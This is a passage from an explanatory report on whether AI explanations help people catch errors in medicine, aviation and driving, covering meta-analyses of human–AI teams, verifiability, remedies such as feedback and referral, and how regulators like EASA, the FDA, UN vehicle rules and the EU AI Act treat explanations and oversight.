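The results of clinical studies are similarly mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, but in two others, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing it explain a wrong answer.

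### People with AI against the better of the two

People with AI usually do better than people alone, but that doesn't show that they are good at catching its errors. To measure that, researchers have to compare the pair with the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared each pair with whichever of the two was better alone. They repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers, almost none from the earlier analysis.

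| Studies | People with AI compared with people alone | People with AI compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 analysis, mostly older kinds of AI | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2026 analysis, generative AI | +0.53 | −0.35 |

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, with only small checks by the researchers, so individual figures may be wrong. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include the AI's score alone. But the two analyses agree, and simple arithmetic shows how both columns can be true at once. Let p be the AI's accuracy, s the share of its right answers that the person spoils, and c the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. The pair's accuracy is then

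p − ps + (1 − p)c

If an AI is right 90% of the time, and a person wrongly changes 10% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones, the two together are right 85% of the time. That is 15 points better than a person who would score 70% alone, but 5 points worse than the AI alone.

The person improves on the AI only if (1 − p)c is greater than ps, which becomes harder as p rises. This fits the 2024 result that pairs did better than the more accurate partner when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. Explanations did not remove that shortfall. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence accounted for when pairs did well in that analysis.

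### Why people accept wrong advice

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Fok and Weld consider the explanation's faithfulness to the model largely irrelevant to this purpose, though it may matter a great deal to a developer.

Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI reports that a path leads from the entrance of a large maze to the exit. Finding one could take a long search, but if the AI draws its path, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The person can then reject a bad path without knowing anything about the AI. This check can't show that a maze has no solution, because a path that crosses a wall rules out only that path, and an AI that reports no path has nothing to draw.

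A heat map on a chest X-ray does not give the radiologist a way to check the classifier's diagnosis. If it highlights the lower left lung, the radiologist knows where to look but still has to decide whether the cloudiness there is pneumonia, which was the original task. Even with proof that those pixels determined the classifier's output, the radiologist would still have to make that decision. A map might help more with a hairline fracture, which a radiologist may recognise at once when the map points to it. But if the map highlights nothing, the radiologist still has to read the whole scan.

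Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in three of the other 24, and in those three people also beat both when they saw just the AI's answer and confidence score. But Fok and Weld did the sorting after the results were public, so knowing the outcomes may have influenced them. The two groups can also be hard to tell apart. Two of the experiments used written reasons to help people answer multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Fok and Weld counted only the one with interactive reasons as allowing verification.

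This account does not easily explain the results for radiologists who saw GPT-4's stated reasoning. They could compare many of its statements with the patient's description, yet they accepted about 30% of its wrong diagnoses, the same as without the reasoning. A reader can confirm every fact in an argument and still not know whether the diagnosis follows. Similarly, people watching the simulated car easily noticed when it mislabelled a pedestrian as a cyclist, but they learned little from this about whether it was driving safely. People need a way to check the answer itself in order to catch a wrong one.

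#### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance, following wrong advice, as partly a choice about effort. In a simple version of this idea, a person checks the advice when

qB > C

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, B is the benefit of catching an error and C is the cost of checking.

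They varied the effort required and the reward for correct answers in experiments that included maze tasks. When the task was harder, explanations reduced overreliance compared with the AI's answer alone, presumably because using the explanation took much less work than solving the problem. Explanations that were harder to understand increased overreliance, and a bonus for correct answers reduced it. Participants also gave up some of their payment to have an AI with clearer explanations.

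The effect of the bonus is the most informative of these results because the bonus can't have made explanations easier to verify. People must sometimes have been able to check the advice but not bothered. The effort of checking may also explain why a system that is rarely wrong is difficult to oversee. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always reveals an error. For each error found, a person spends an average of ten minutes checking if the AI is wrong one time in five, and 200 minutes if it is wrong one time in a hundred. An explanation that halves the time for each check would still leave 100 minutes of checking per error in the second case.

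This doesn't imply that paying physicians more would make them catch errors. They already have strong reasons to avoid harming a patient, and extra pay won't teach them that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia.

#### Persuasive reasons

Reasons can also persuade people whether or not the answer is right. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas, 2026) proposes that an explanation influences which possibilities come to mind. A physician who reads a fluent case for pneumonia may look for further signs of pneumonia and never think of a blood clot in the lung. The physician may then weigh the evidence carefully, but only for pneumonia. On this account, two physicians who trust the software equally can rely on it differently because they started with different alternatives in mind.

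This is an opinion article without new data, but the skin-cancer experiment fits its general claim well. In that experiment, written reasons gave lay people their largest gain when the classifier was right and their largest loss when it was wrong. Pham and colleagues also expect explanations that name alternatives to widen the range of diagnoses people consider, but this more specific prediction fits the evidence less well. The radiologists who received a list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice far more often than those who received only one, though the comparison rests on few errors. The list may have lacked the finding or test that would distinguish the first diagnosis from the second, which Pham and colleagues consider important.

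The three accounts are compatible. Someone who can't check an answer, or doesn't think it worth the effort, must rely mostly on how convincing the reasons sound. An experiment to separate the accounts would have to vary how convincing an explanation is while keeping it equally easy to check.

### Other ways to catch errors

Several remedies don't depend on a better post-hoc explanation. There is less evidence for them than for explanations, and much of it comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways.

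| Remedy | Reported result |
|---|---|
| The person judges before seeing the advice | Can reduce overreliance, according to work cited by Pham and colleagues. One clinical study found better performance when the advice came first (Jackson and colleagues) |
| The system shows how certain it is | Better diagnoses overall in one clinical study, but worse ones when the AI was highly certain (Jackson and colleagues) |
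| People and AI divide the work | Better results than other arrangements, against both people alone and the better of the two (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026) |
| The person learns the right answer after each case | With explanations, +0.30 against the better of the two, compared with −0.31 for explanations without feedback (Berger and colleagues) |
| The model is interpretable by design | No significant difference from post-hoc explanations in people's decisions, in two studies cited by Fok and Weld |

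The conflict in the first row may arise because people who have already committed to an answer may reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. If the system is usually right, the harm from rejecting right advice can outweigh the benefit of rejecting wrong advice. In the skin study, whether people judged before or after seeing the advice made almost no difference to final accuracy. Judging first therefore makes most sense where the person is about as accurate as the system, or where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. Pham and colleagues recommend that the person also write down at least one alternative. A physician may have time to do this, but a safety driver does not.

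Showing a model's uncertainty doesn't let anyone verify its answer, but it can help by showing people where to look harder. The stated certainty has to be well calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% certainty are right. Pham and colleagues point out that even a well-calibrated percentage doesn't indicate which other diagnosis a physician should consider. In another study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain, perhaps because only the experts could think of alternatives.

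#### Referring doubtful cases

A system can also handle the cases it is most certain about and refer the rest to a person. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 scans. It keeps the 800 it is most certain about and gets 770 of them right. It refers the other 200 to radiologists, though it would have got 65% of those right itself. If the radiologists get 80% of the referred scans right, the total rises to 930. If those scans are difficult for everyone and the radiologists get only 60% right, the total falls to 890, which is worse than using the classifier alone.

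In either case, nobody looks at the 30 wrong answers among the scans the classifier kept. A classifier that relies on a shortcut is especially dangerous here because it may assign very high confidence whenever it detects the marker in the corner. A hospital could at least estimate the number of such errors by having radiologists read a random sample of the scans the classifier kept.

The 2026 analysis found an encouraging result for dividing work between people and AI, but it did not test this arrangement directly. The result covers any such division, including one where each does a different part of the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe their comparison as exploratory, since studies that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

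#### Feedback

Training with feedback has the largest reported difference, but there is little evidence for it. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 gave participants the right answer after each case. None of them compared groups with and without this feedback, so the difference could come from the tasks. The 95% interval for explanations with feedback runs from −0.18 to 0.48. This includes zero, so a person and a machine together may have done no better than the better of the two alone. For explanations without feedback, the interval runs from −0.48 to −0.11.

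There is still good reason to expect feedback to help. A typical participant in these studies had a single session of about 30 cases, no practice and no way to find out which advice had been wrong. With feedback, someone could learn which kinds of case the AI tends to fail on and how its explanations look when it does. Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback mattered in studies without explanations, which fits the idea that people use explanations to recognise the kinds of case the AI gets wrong.

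Air traffic controllers and pilots could get such feedback in a simulator within minutes. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and often gets none for a patient whose scan looked normal. A hospital could instead train its staff on old scans with known outcomes, if it includes enough that the software got wrong.

#### Interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model can do the job. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model. If it were, it would compute the same thing as the model, and nobody would need the model. When an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% of cases it is wrong for.

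Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. With structured data and meaningful features, such as age or a blood test result, the difference is often small. One of Rudin's examples is a short list of rules that uses only a person's age, sex and number of past offences. It predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used.

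One objection is that this applies to only some tasks, since many modern models, including language models, have no known interpretable version. The prototype network for mammograms is a partial answer, though people still can't interpret how it measures similarity.

The other reply is that, for users, Fok and Weld's argument applies to interpretable models as much as to heat maps. A physician who can read every coefficient in a risk formula knows exactly how it reached 40%, but not whether this patient will have a heart attack. The two studies Fok and Weld cite support this. Haag found too few experiments with interpretable models to compare them with post-hoc explanations.

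Neither reply affects Rudin's argument as it applies to developers and auditors, where it is probably stronger. If a rule list included the type of X-ray machine, anyone reading it could find that shortcut before the model was used on patients.

### When the system is more accurate than the person

The value of a human overseer is hardest to establish when the system is much more accurate than the person. Microsoft reported such a gap on 22 October 2026 in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published alongside a paper in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and was right in 83% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored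 80% and physicians 47%.

The task was closer to real diagnosis than the short case descriptions in most of the earlier experiments. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of it. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only what each question or test would have shown, and invents plausible results for tests missing from the file. A second language model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a diagnosis that scores at least 4 counts as correct. In MAI-DxO, one model plays five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis.

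These scores limit what a second opinion can add. If they apply to the same cases, only the physician is right in at most 17% of them, and only the system is right in at least 47%. When just one of them is right, it is the system at least 3.8 times as often as the physician. A physician who overruled the system at every disagreement would be back to the 36% scored without it.

Selective overruling could still help. By the earlier formula, an overseer improves on a system that is right 83% of the time only if the share of its wrong diagnoses they correct is at least 4.9 times the share of its right diagnoses they change to wrong ones. A physician who changes 5% of the right diagnoses to wrong ones has to correct more than 24% of the wrong ones. To correct a diagnosis, the physician has to find the right one, not just doubt the system's, and these cases are probably harder than average. For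 a system that is right 99% of the time, the required ratio rises from 4.9 to 99.

Fok and Weld ask whether such a system should work alone, since an overseer who trusts it blindly because of its explanations doesn't provide meaningful oversight. But an overseer who stops one fatal treatment but causes several harmless delays may still be worth having, even though the pair's accuracy falls. The physician may also know things that the system doesn't, for instance that two patients' blood samples were swapped or that the patient will refuse surgery. In Microsoft's simulation, the system and the physicians could obtain the same information, so the scores don't reflect this advantage.

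A physician can also confirm a diagnosis they would never have thought of, because some diseases are hard to suspect but have a conclusive test. Nori and colleagues' simulation reveals findings specific to one disease only to someone who orders the exact confirming test. A system that named such a test along with its diagnosis would let the physician catch an error without being the better diagnostician. This works less well when the test is risky or slow, or when no single test can rule the disease out.

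Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. The comparison will show whether the system's lead over physicians holds with real patients. To measure how well physicians oversee the system, the study would need another group of physicians who see its diagnoses, including the wrong ones, and decide which to accept.

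## What do regulators accept as evidence?

Regulators in aviation, medicine and driving mostly judge a machine learning system by its test results and records of how the developer built it. Several also ask for explanations, but none of the rules and standards below sets a minimum level of faithfulness for them, and few call for evidence that an explanation improves people's decisions.

### Europe's approach to aircraft

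The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs in the EU. Its rules for ordinary software assume that a developer can trace each piece of code to a written requirement, which nobody can do for a neural network's weights. The usual check that tests have run all the code also means little for a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every neuron takes some part in every calculation, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

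EASA's alternative is learning assurance, a set of checks on the data, the training and the finished network. It grew out of CoDANN, a project with the Swiss company Daedalean that ended in 2020. Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through matching tests. CoDANN added a second V for the learning, which makes a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps. For a network that estimates braking distance, they might look like this:

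1. State the conditions the network must handle and the largest error allowed.
2. Collect data for those conditions, and keep separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Choose the candidate designs and the measures of success before training starts.
4. Train the candidates and pick the best.
5. Test that one network on the data held back for testing.
6. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
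7. Test the converted network, including its speed and use of memory.
8. Check independently that the team used the data correctly and that the data cover the conditions in step 1.
9. Check the whole system against its original requirements.

Step 7 matters because rounding and other changes can make the installed network behave differently from the trained one. Step 8 should reveal, for example, that the data contain no wet runways. The network could still score well in step 5 if the test data had the same gap.

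In March 2024 EASA set out objectives for each of these steps in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is guidance, not law, though EASA can apply it to individual projects. The paper also limits how critical a learned component may be. Aviation grades components from level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, whose failure has no effect on safety. EASA will not at first accept learned components at level A or B. For networks trained without labelled data, it will accept only level D.

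Developers who replace a simulation with a network must also document how accurate the simulation is and deal with the uncertainty that the network adds. These requirements address the gap noted earlier in the braking-distance proofs.

#### Separate explanations for engineers and users

The concept paper has nine objectives on explanation for engineers, certifiers and investigators, and ten for users such as pilots and controllers. The first nine should help engineers connect inputs with outputs, find remaining bias and show that the network has no unintended behaviour. EASA mentions saliency maps and local approximations (the approach LIME takes) as possible methods, but calls this material illustrative and expects it to change. EASA does not specify in the objectives how a developer should show that a saliency map is faithful. A developer who used such a map to argue that a network has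 no shortcut would be relying on a kind of evidence that failed several of the tests described earlier.

Some of the objectives in this first group can be met without a post-hoc explanation. The system has to indicate how confident it is and detect inputs outside the conditions it was designed for. It also has to record enough data for investigators to reconstruct the order of its inputs and outputs before an accident. If the system is on board, the data has to be stored on a memory unit that survives a crash. The Tempe investigators relied on a log of this kind.

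EASA asks that explanations for users let them judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. This is close to Fok and Weld's idea that an explanation helps when it lets someone verify the answer. However, EASA suggests complying by considering including information such as the system's goal, its sources and the weight it gave to each factor. A display could contain all of this and still not help a controller reject bad advice.

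Under another objective, the developer should ensure the "validity" of each explanation. This is the closest the paper comes to requiring faithfulness, but validity is the only attribute of a user's explanation for which the paper suggests no way to comply. A developer could offer a randomisation test, a deletion test or the opinion of test pilots as evidence, and the earlier sections showed that these can give opposite results for the same explanation.

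EASA's paper handles time pressure more convincingly, accepting that an explanation may not help during an urgent event and can be given afterwards instead. It also counts what pilots learn in training as a form of explanation, because they can use that knowledge to interpret the system's behaviour in flight. The demands also depend on the system's role. A display that only detects traffic better than before needs no new kind of explanation, but a system that recommends a diversion airport does.

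#### The proposed rules

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal would keep its initial limit on criticality and would not allow a certified system to continue learning in service. A second proposal is meant to connect the general specifications to existing rules for aircraft and air traffic control. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that it would follow in 2026, but EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference listed only the first proposal (EASA, 2026).

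EASA also published a draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with a person supervising remotely or with nobody present (EASA, 2026). When nobody is present, there is no user to receive an explanation, so approval would have to depend on other evidence.

The September paper says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions, and the Tempe crash is a good reason to do so.

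### Formal proofs as evidence for aviation

In the ForMuLA project, EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace examined whether formal methods could support learning assurance. They concluded in an April 2023 report that developers can use these methods to assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, which are among the objectives in the concept paper. They demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error would not immediately endanger a flight.

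The main obstacle, which EASA also notes, is that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs. The report recommends no particular tool. A proof is therefore acceptable in principle as part of the evidence, but EASA does not require one, and a developer would still have to show that the property is the right one to prove.

A follow-up project, MLEAP, worked on that wider question with Airbus Protect and two other organisations. In *MLEAP*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues tried out methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, aircraft damage inspection and ACAS Xu. They found no single method that could establish whether a dataset was complete and representative, and every result needed expert interpretation. This limits proofs as well as tests, because a proof covers only the inputs in its specification.

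The September paper says that an AI-based tool needs its own approval if people rely on its output unchecked, but may not if somebody fully and independently verifies that output. If authorities applied the same principle to neural-network verifiers, developers would have a practical reason to use the ones that produce checkable proofs.

### The United States and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual projects instead of general objectives. A developer proposes a way to show that a new function is safe, and the FAA records what it will accept in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and two colleagues describe one such agreement, for a small Collins neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. All three work in industry, Cofer for Collins and the other two for helicopter manufacturers.

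Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and test results. It did not include explanations of individual recommendations. The pilot chooses the altitude, and the function is at level D, meaning a bad recommendation would have minor consequences. The FAA made no allowance for the network being only one part of a larger system.

The FAA wants evidence about the finished network more than about the process that produced it. In meetings with industry, it has said that developers should write requirements for characteristics including the expected error, the confidence in an output, the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Verifiers could directly provide evidence on sensitivity.

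The FAA has also supported a more abstract approach called Overarching Properties, in which the developer has to argue that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The third property is difficult to show for neural networks, because nobody can point to the weights that are extra. A network may, for example, have learned a shortcut that no one intended.

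*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applied both approaches to an experimental network that recognises which type of light is plugged into an aircraft's electronics. Mistaking another device for a light could start a fire. The network met key objectives of EASA's process, but many others did not apply because EASA wrote them for systems that work with people. Arguing from the Overarching Properties revealed several weaknesses in the technology. One case study cannot settle which approach is better, but it shows that rules centred on users can leave gaps for components that have no users.

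Developers hope that a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, will let them prepare one set of evidence for both EASA and the FAA. The standard uses the W-shaped process. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first version in mid-2026 and said it would cover only levels C and D, because the working group had not agreed on how to treat A and B. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking, and the FAA worried that it put too much weight on process. Publishing the standard would therefore not guarantee that both authorities accept the same evidence.

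### Medical software in the United States

In the United States, decision-support software must explain its recommendations to avoid regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline. Its recommendations must be for a health professional, not a patient. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

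Under the first condition, an X-ray classifier remains subject to device regulation however faithful its heat maps are. The fourth condition matters for software that reads records and suggests a treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, inputs, the logic of its method, the data behind it and its validation results. It also recommends telling the clinician which relevant patient information is missing.

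Most of this describes the software in general, not why it made a particular recommendation. The exemption also depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, and the law does not require an experiment showing that they can do it. The experiment with radiologists and GPT-4 suggests that access to the reasons may not amount to independent review, although the exemption would not cover software that reads scans.

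The FDA recognises that review takes time, and its guidance does not exempt software for urgent decisions. The 2026 revision is more lenient than the previous version in one respect. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation leaves the clinician with no listed alternative to compare it with, although listing alternatives did not help the radiologists.

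#### Software that counts as a device

For software that it still regulates as a medical device, the FDA mainly wants evidence of performance. The maker of software that helps radiologists find tumours may have to run a reader study, in which radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. This measures the effect of the whole product. If the software shows a heat map alongside its prediction, the study does not separate their effects unless the company adds a group that sees only the prediction.

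The FDA also expects usability tests for many devices. Its human-factors guidance of 2016 suggests at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If a confusing display would mislead one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 15 participants is misled is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79%

A test of this size can uncover a common misunderstanding, but it is far too small to show whether an explanation makes people accept 35% of wrong advice instead of 30%.

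The FDA goes further on explanations in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It warns that explanatory displays can mislead users if the developer has not validated them for the model and its intended users, and it recommends testing both their faithfulness to the model and their effect on users. This recommendation applies only to displays that a developer chooses to include, and the guidance does not require every device to explain its outputs. The four criteria that Lago and colleagues proposed for testing explanations are research by FDA staff and are not a condition of approval either.

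### Rules for automated driving

UN vehicle regulations are binding in many countries, including those of the EU, but not in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. These systems must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help decide what is preventable, the regulation includes a model of a competent human driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger of another car cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g.

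Suppose a car cuts in and the automated car is closing on it at 10 metres per second. The model driver would close the gap by about 11.5 metres before braking and by another 9.5 while slowing to the other car's speed. If the gap is less than 21 metres when the danger becomes noticeable, the model driver would crash too, so the collision does not count as preventable. An assessor can check a system against this standard in a simulator or on a track, without knowing why the system braked.

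The regulation treats human oversight in a similar way. The car has to monitor whether the driver is available and prompt them to take over in good time. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds after the prompt before it starts to stop. It also has to record such events. It does not have to tell the driver the reason for the prompt. That omission is defensible on the evidence so far, because explanations did not significantly shorten drivers' response times in the simulator study described earlier.

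A broader UN regulation for automated driving, which a UN working party endorsed in draft in January 2026, requires several kinds of evidence. The manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument that supports each claim about safety with stated evidence. The manufacturer must also pass an audit of how it manages safety, submit the vehicle to tests and report on how the vehicle behaves in service.

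Two voluntary standards describe how to build such a case. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is for products that operate without a human supervisor. It lists topics that the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a minimum number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is for AI components in road vehicles and extends the industry's older safety standards to cover matters such as training data.

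In a safety case, an explanation counts only as far as it supports a particular claim. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car detects pedestrians away from crosswalks, a situation Uber's car in Tempe failed to allow for. Heat maps centred on pedestrians would be weak evidence, because they could look plausible without showing what the network relied on. The manufacturer would have much stronger evidence if it removed the crosswalk from a set of images and measured how many pedestrians the network then missed.

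### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is a general law for all sectors. Three of its articles concern explanation and oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its accuracy and limits, and, where applicable, how it can provide information that helps explain its output.
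- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.
- Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of them prescribes a test of faithfulness. Article 13 could come close to requiring faithful explanations in practice, because a false explanation doesn't help anyone interpret an output, but the Act doesn't say how to check whether an explanation is faithful. Article 14 names automation bias, but it is easier to show that people are aware of the bias than that they resist it. For example, a hospital could train all its radiologists about the bias without measuring how often they follow wrong advice.

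In medicine, Article 86 also applies only to uses on a separate list in the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency or deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. A classifier that helps to diagnose pneumonia is usually high-risk because it is a medical device, and that alone does not give the patient a right under Article 86.

#### Dates, cars and aircraft

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied its high-risk requirements to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to amend both the Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation. It would postpone the high-risk requirements to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. On either timetable, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind the makers of medical devices in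 December 2026. They already apply to the listed uses under the original dates, but not under the proposed ones. The proposal would not postpone Article 86 itself, but it would postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and without those rules the right in Article 86 would have little effect.

The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, so Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 108 imposes this duty for aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. The explanations that pilots must get will therefore depend on EASA's final rules. For drivers, they will depend on the vehicle rules, which for now cover performance much more than explanations.

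### Should regulators require explanations or performance?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes the most demanding position. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use in aviation. One argument for this view is that a model can test well by relying on a shortcut, such as the marker in the corner of the X-rays, and a heat map might reveal that shortcut to an engineer.

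Testing also becomes impractical for the most dangerous failures. If a system fails with probability p in each hour, the chance of seeing no failure in n hours is about e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, a developer therefore needs

n ≥ 3/p

hours without a failure. Aviation customarily limits major failures to about one in 100,000 flight hours, which would take 300,000 hours to show. For catastrophic failures the limit is one in a billion, and the 3 billion hours needed would take a single aircraft about 340,000 years. The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble later service and that nobody changes the network.

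Explanations don't necessarily fill this gap, because a thousand sensible heat maps provide almost no evidence about a failure that occurs once in a billion hours. Developers of conventional software face the same problem with rare failures, and deal with it through careful design, review and independent backups. For learned systems, a proof about a small network or a simple verified layer around a large one fits that tradition better than a post-hoc explanation does.

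One argument for relying on performance evidence is that explanations help only slightly on average, and persuasive ones can do harm when the advice is wrong. A rule that merely requires an explanation would reward developers for producing plausible ones. Regulators have also approved many drugs based on clinical trials before anyone fully understood how the drugs worked.

The comparison with drugs has limits because a classifier's accuracy, unlike a tablet, may change when a hospital buys a new scanner. Performance evidence for software therefore has to include tests at new sites and monitoring after approval. It should also include tests with the people who will use the software, since their accuracy with it can differ from the software's accuracy alone.

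The two demands conflict less if a regulator asks what each explanation is for. A developer who cites heat maps as evidence that a network has no shortcut should have to show that the method detects shortcuts planted deliberately. A company that presents an explanation as a safeguard against wrong advice should have to test it with users who are given some wrong advice. An explanation that serves neither purpose could remain optional, though it might still mislead someone. Patients and others affected by a decision may be owed reasons regardless of the effect on accuracy, and Article 86 protects this interest.

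The table compares what each regime asks for.

| Regime | Proof | Testing | Explanation | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper (guidance) | Optional support, for example on robustness | On held-back data, then again on the aircraft's computer | Separate objectives for engineers and users; must be "valid", with no set test | User keeps full oversight in Issue 2; the draft of Issue 3 explores systems without it |
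| FAA, project by project | No general requirement | Evidence about the finished network, such as its error and sensitivity | None listed for individual outputs in the Collins project | Pilot makes the decision in the Collins project |
| US decision support exempt from device rules | None | No FDA review before sale | Clinician must be able to review the basis of the advice | Clinician must not have to rely mainly on the software |
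| US medical devices | No general requirement | Performance, sometimes with clinicians using the device | Not always required; draft guidance suggests validating it | Usability tests for many devices |
| UN Regulation 157 | No general requirement | Track and road tests, plus an audit | No reason required for a takeover request | Driver must be available to take over |
| UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | Possible evidence for a claim | Whatever the safety case needs | Possible evidence for a claim | UL 4600 assumes no human supervisor |
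| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No general requirement | Accuracy and robustness suited to the purpose | Output must be interpretable; right to an explanation for some decisions | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system |
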